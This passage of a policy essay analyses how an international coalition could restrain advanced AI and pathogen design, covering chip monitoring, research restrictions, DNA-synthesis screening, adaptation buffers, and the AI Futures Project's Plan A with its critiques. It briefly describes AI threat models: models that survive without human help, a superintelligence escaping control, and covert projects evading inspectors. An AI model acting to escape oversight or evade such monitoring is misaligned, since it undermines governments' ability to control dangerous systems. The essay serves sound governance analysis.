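As the coalition's share shrinks, its trade penalties hurt less because outsiders can sell more to each other. The coalition can offset this by admitting new members. In the middle row, it would have to admit countries producing about 43 percent of the outsiders' output to bring its share back to 70 percent in year 50.

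Outsiders may grow faster than the coalition for reasons unrelated to the restraint. Poorer countries often grow faster because they can adopt technology that already exists elsewhere. A ban on pathogen design would cost members almost nothing, since very little legitimate business depends on it. A ban on more capable AI could cost a lot, but if outsiders obeyed it too, everyone would give up the same source of growth and the coalition's share would not have to fall. That ban puts members at a disadvantage only if outsiders build the forbidden systems and can control them.

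In that case the disadvantage could grow quickly. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines that advanced AI lets the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 percent, which would give the United States a ninefold advantage in ten years. If outsiders grew at the higher rate and members at the lower, a coalition with 70 percent of world output would lose its majority in less than four years.

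Members would still benefit from the AI they already have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet has, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

### Which losses of control governments could reverse

A coalition whose ability to enforce restraint weakens for a few years can sometimes restore it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI itself and judges how hard each would be to undo.

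| Barnett's judgment | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; states fail to deter and punish violators |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers learn to train models across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitics changes, for example by becoming more multipolar |
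| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithms keep improving; a new method, or running models for longer, makes training limits ineffective; somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help |

Everything in the last row involves information, which people can copy but can't reliably destroy. For example, developers keep many copies of a model on different chips during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model has been deleted. The reversible failures mostly involve political decisions, which a later government can change.

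However, a reversible failure can cause an irreversible one. In Barnett's scheme, weak enforcement can make research restrictions fail, and the resulting improvements in algorithms can lead to a dangerous model. A coalition could resume enforcement after a five-year lapse, but it could not make researchers forget what they had learned in the meantime. Barnett adds that nobody would recognize the point of no return in advance, so he recommends acting early. The ratings are his own judgments, without probabilities or dates.

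### Slowing the research that lowers costs

If better algorithms are almost impossible to take back, the coalition has to prevent people from discovering them. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Interviews, which the MIRI agreement also relies on, would be one way to enforce these restrictions. A government would have trouble recruiting the few leading researchers for a secret program without anyone noticing.

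People disagree about how far the restrictions should go. When the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters that includes Kokotajlo, announced a plan for slowing AI down, one commenter objected that it did too little to stop ideas from spreading. The commenter wanted penalties for researchers who passed on advances, and cited American secrecy rules on radar and nuclear weapons as evidence that governments can restrict knowledge for a long time. One of the plan's authors replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, but was open to them if there were political will and a way to limit that harm.

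The precedents are weaker than they look, because the United States kept radar research secret so that it could go on developing radar while its enemies could not. A restraint coalition wants nobody to make the discovery, including its own governments. Another commenter argued that if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and somebody found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and either could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from small groups, but the two governments best able to exploit it would still have it.

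Research restrictions also work only while people do the research, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists but not copies of a model running in a hidden data center. Barnett says that AI companies are racing to automate AI research and that success would make restraint much harder. This is a serious problem for a ban that has to last decades, because the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would hold for thirty years only if algorithmic progress stayed below about 1.3x a year.

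### Monitoring many actors cheaply

A coalition can also accept that more actors will want the forbidden technology and look for ways to monitor them all without spending much more, an approach Sytsma's model supports. For a ban on more capable AI, monitoring data centers would work better than monitoring everyone who might want to build it. Barnett suggests that governments limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power instead. The chips would then stay in a small number of large data centers, however many customers used them. New chips could also be designed to work only if their location is repeatedly verified.

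This kind of monitoring might be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. For a $10 billion data center, that would be $10 million to $100 million.

A violator might try to avoid data centers by linking ordinary devices over the internet. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialized AI chips. The same article cites an estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers. Nobody could arrange that secretly, but if better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year,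 after about six years training the same model would take only one device in every 10,000 to 20,000.

AI could make inspection cheaper still. Models could compare satellite images, electricity records and customs data for thousands of sites, so human inspectors would only need to visit the suspicious ones. A model could also examine a company's confidential code on a sealed computer and report only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspection costs would then depend mainly on the price of running the models, which tends to fall, and much less on the number of trained inspectors.

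Much of this technology is not ready. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a 2026 workshop where about 40 people planned how to prepare verification tools, and says that efforts to build up the field are only beginning. Rival governments would also have to agree on a model that neither could secretly alter. More money and time might solve these problems.

A ban on more capable AI creates a harder problem, because it also limits the coalition's own inspectors to permitted models, while a successful violator can use a better model against them. AI-assisted inspection is therefore most useful against violators that haven't yet built one. This matters much less for a ban on pathogen design, because the coalition can keep improving its inspectors' AI.

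### Controlling what turns a capability into harm

Sytsma expects controls on AI models to fail eventually, and advises governments to focus in the long run on the inputs needed to turn a model's capabilities into harm. These inputs may stay scarce long after the models become common.

Pathogens are the clearest example. A model can suggest a genetic sequence, but somebody still has to obtain the DNA and grow the organism. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that synthesize it, and these companies can check the customer and the sequence before shipping. A coalition that required these checks would need to watch the suppliers, who are far fewer than the people with a copied model.

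Practical skill may also be scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together resembled producing a virus from DNA. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Only four people in the group with AI (about 5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the group without (about 6.6 percent).

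This suggests that advice from a mid-2025 model could not replace experience at the bench. But with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. An effect near the top of that range would worry governments. Later models are also more capable, and a group that already includes a trained biologist might benefit in ways that a trial of novices can't measure.

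Controls on DNA also have gaps. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A buyer needs only one careless supplier, so a few countries without checks could undo much of what the others achieve. Laboratories can also buy machines to make their own DNA. If these become cheap and capable enough, the coalition will have to watch their owners as well, and the number of actors it must monitor will start to grow again. Manufacturers could build checks into the machines, which would help until somebody learned to disable them.

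Superintelligence has no comparable list of downstream inputs. A system much smarter than people might do harm by hacking computers, spending money or persuading someone to help it, and a government can't ration all of these. The scarce input is the chips, which are needed earlier, to train the system. A coalition that feared engineered diseases could therefore narrow its ban to downstream inputs, but such a ban would offer little protection against superintelligence.

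### Defenses and adaptation buffers

A coalition can also try to make violations less harmful, as Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). After a leading developer first demonstrates a capability, some time passes before it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to have. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare, because they probably can't stop the capability from spreading.

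If a capability first costs C to develop, becomes widely affordable at c, and gets cheaper by a factor of g each year, the buffer lasts ln(C/c) / ln g years. A fall from $100 million to $100,000 would take 6.3 years at 3x a year, three years at 10x, and 1.7 years at 60x. In six years a government could improve ventilation in hospitals and schools, stockpile protective masks, and build factories that can quickly switch to a new vaccine, but it would struggle to do all of that in 1.7 years.

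The buffer also requires the first developer to reveal what its model can do and to keep the weights secure. If it developed the capability in secret, defenders would start preparing late, and if somebody stole or published the weights, there would be almost no buffer. Each new capability also starts a new buffer period, so a country may still be preparing for one capability when the next arrives.

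Good defenses would help deter attacks, because a group seeking mass death has less to gain from a disease that doctors can contain. They would also make a single failure survivable, so the coalition would no longer have to stop every violator. But prevention would still matter a great deal. If a hundred secret laboratories each had a 1 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance of at least one release in a given year would be 63 percent. If defenses contained nine releases in ten, the yearly chance of an uncontained outbreak would fall to about 10 percent, but the chance over thirty years would still be 95 percent. To keep the thirty-year risk to 5 percent, defenses would have to contain about 998 releases in every 1,000, or the coalition would have to close most of the laboratories.

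Attackers may also have a lasting advantage. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a passage from the AI Futures Project's plan that calls bioweapons "very offense dominant" and recommends substantial defenses, but describes prevention as strongly preferable. A buffer may not work at all against superintelligence, because if the first system to reach that capability escapes control, nobody has time to adapt.

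### Universal membership or a dominant authority

If every state joined the coalition, there would be no outside states to gain on it, and no state would openly act as a patron. The Montreal Protocol, which controls CFCs, achieved universal membership. But members can still cheat, as some did under that treaty, and private groups don't sign treaties. Universal membership would change the enforcers' legal position more than their practical one, because they could inspect any site with its government's agreement but would still have to find it.

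In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what it would take to go further. He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing something nearly everyone condemns, states have no reliable way to solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would use a destructive technology.

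An easily copied weapon would therefore require what Bostrom calls preventive policing, or stopping people before they act. He imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring about 8 billion people would cost around $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1 percent of world output, so even monitoring everyone might be affordable. Bostrom discusses the dangers of such a system and does not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

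A dominant authority might also last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, would make extremely stable institutions possible. An institution could store a detailed digital record of its goals and correct any copying errors. Its staff could be AI systems that did not age, change their minds or retire, and that consulted the record whenever they were uncertain. The paper argues that if the world's main powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years.

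A coalition that bans more capable AI can't get its stability this way, because it would first have to build what it forbids and make sure the system followed the recorded goals. For its early decades, it would have to rely on ordinary governments, which change their minds. A coalition concerned only with pathogens could use more capable AI, but it would then depend on someone having developed that AI safely.

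A ban could also remain in force after the reasons for it had gone. If the authority were mistaken about a danger, or if its leaders used the ban to protect themselves, there might be nobody able to correct it. An authority that can stop a secret laboratory anywhere can also stop a newspaper or an opposition party. Elections and courts can restrain it only while it allows them to, and there would be no foreign government left to shelter dissidents or offer a better example.

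Milder arrangements raise the same concern. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would let governments connect monitoring devices to data centers. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that this would make it technically trivial for a government to read almost everything people asked AI to do. It says the plan would eventually allow 100 billion H100-equivalents to run without a guarantee that providers delete customers' data, but only 100,000, a millionth as many, with a full guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work with much more private computing, and that every other plan except a complete halt carried at least as much risk of surveillance. The same author accepted that governments could adopt the monitoring and drop the privacy rules.

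### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what it thinks governments should do about AI itself. The project wants the restraint to be temporary. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, and the plan delays it until 2040.

The United States and China would first declare their AI chips and pause the training of new models. They would take joint control of chip production and move existing chips to data centers that each could audit. From the early 2030s, both would let AI improve under a shared ceiling that they raised together. In the mid-2030s they would stop again, with AI about as capable as the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems, confined to guarded data centers, would then work on *alignment*, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people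 intend. Companies would have to publish their research methods throughout, so others could check them and catch up. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

*Introducing Plan A* assumes that each side will cheat as much as it can, and estimates that investigators could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centers that would be hard to hide, and chip companies' customer records would lead investigators to nearly all the others. If there were 20.2 million chips, the number Epoch AI has counted, about 300,000 would go untraced, three times as many as Fithian estimates OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra.

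This is tolerable under Plan A because the test is how far a covert project lags behind the legal ones. In one branch of the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Running at half of peak speed, they would pass the MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^24 operations in a little over an hour, which means that agreement would already have failed. In Plan A, the rest of the world has about 400 times as much computing power and keeps improving its own AI, at least until the second pause.

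In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan argues that a covert project would struggle to stay hidden, and that inspectors' monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal models for its research. The project would also have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Alexander reports that the authors expect such a project to need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

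This depends heavily on research being slow. By a rough calculation, the project could make up a 30-fold shortage of computing power in ten years if its methods improved by 1.4x a year, but in about three years if they improved by 3x a year. The published estimate may still be right, because making up the shortage would only bring the project level with where the companies were before the deal, and a project with few chips can run fewer experiments. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its modeling of covert projects as a best guess, with substantial uncertainty remaining.

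Alexander thinks the coalition should achieve its purpose within a decade or two, for three main reasons. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, and he cites the American and Russian nuclear arms treaties, which lasted a few decades. A covert project gets closer to success each year. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once an ordinary university could train a dangerous model, no inspection system could give rivals enough confidence. He adds that a long delay would prolong other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

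#### What happens if the deal collapses

The plan would leave the world with far more computing power than it had at the start. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calls this computing power, along with unused software, "dry tinder", because a country that abandoned the deal could suddenly use all of it. The added danger depends on how risky an uncontrolled race would have been without the plan. If that race was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, a faster one can't be much worse. If the risk was 10 percent, because a shortage of chips would have kept progress slow, the plan could raise it dramatically.

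*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also points out that more companies and countries would become able to start such a race during the 2030s. Plan A would spread AI widely to keep a few companies or governments from dominating everyone else, but this would also leave an enforcement coalition with more potential violators if the deal failed.

The plan would keep enforcement feasible through "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize or destroy them. American chips would also stop working if China stopped sending them encrypted authorization messages. If the deal collapsed, both countries would lose the added computing power and return to roughly where they began.

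Like MAIM, this threat lacks a trigger as clear as a nuclear attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that a country that depended less on AI than its rival could destroy both sides' chips just to gain an advantage. It also criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. When a Chinese company makes a worrying discovery in the scenario, the two presidents shout, bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. An author replied that even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present.

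#### Whether states would keep wanting the deal

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman accepts that monitoring can reveal a violation but argues that it cannot give either government a reason to keep the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change.

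Friedman gives the distribution of benefits as an example. Plan A would attract China by offering it access to American research and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal instead preserved a large American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Better inspection wouldn't help, because the two governments would disagree about who should come out ahead. He also thinks the plan treats Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as minor complications, although each could demand something in return for its cooperation.

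This is a strong objection to the claim that verification makes such a deal stable, but it doesn't show that no deal could last. Governments frightened enough might accept an uneven bargain, and reliable inspection would at least remove the suspicion that the other side is cheating, which is one reason to leave. Friedman himself favors starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that governments can reverse.

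The people who wrote the plan are not confident either. Friedman reports that they individually gave it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis put the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at about 48 percent. Rodriguez and Cox give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance, and report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it.

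### Permanent enforcement and bought time

The estimated 48 percent chance of failure within ten years is equivalent to about 6.3 percent per year. The table shows how long a coalition would last at that and other rates if the risk stayed the same every year.

| Yearly chance of failure | Chance of lasting 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 22% |
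| 6.3% | 52% | 14% | 4% |

A coalition that wanted a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years would have to keep its yearly risk of failing to about 0.2 percent. The risk would probably change over time. It might fall as inspectors gained experience and governments got used to the rules, or rise as the technology became cheaper and the outsiders richer.

The AI Futures Project calls a complete and lasting halt "Plan S". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says that even a well-run version could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to another race, perhaps in worse conditions. The project would still prefer Plan S if it expected the deal to be stable and thought that building more capable AI early on would do little for safety. The MIRI agreement is closer to Plan S than to Plan A, but it would end if researchers could show they knew how to make superintelligence safe. A commenter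 on the AI Futures Project's announcement favored a third course, in which algorithms would keep improving but governments would severely restrict the supply of chips, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. Eichengreen and colleagues' hardwired pause, which would last a decade or more, has a similar aim.

Enforcement is easier if its goal is only to buy time, because the coalition then has to survive only until it finishes some task. If it has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 74 percent chance of surviving long enough to finish a ten-year task, but only a 40 percent chance for a thirty-year task. The coalition can also use methods that will stop working later, such as control of a chip supply chain that others are slowly copying.

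But the coalition can't know how long the task will take. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years without help from AI, and isn't sure that ten years would be enough even with it. If alignment remained unsolved, Plan A would let the pause continue indefinitely. Governments would then have to maintain the kind of long-term ban that the authors consider unstable, with more chips in the world and more companies near the frontier than if they had stopped AI development at the start.

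The coalition's work in the meantime also has to remain useful after enforcement ends. Vaccine factories, better ventilation and DNA synthesizers with built-in checks would keep protecting people after a ban on pathogen design failed. A safe method for building superintelligence would offer less protection if it were slower than an unsafe one, because a violator in a hurry could ignore it.
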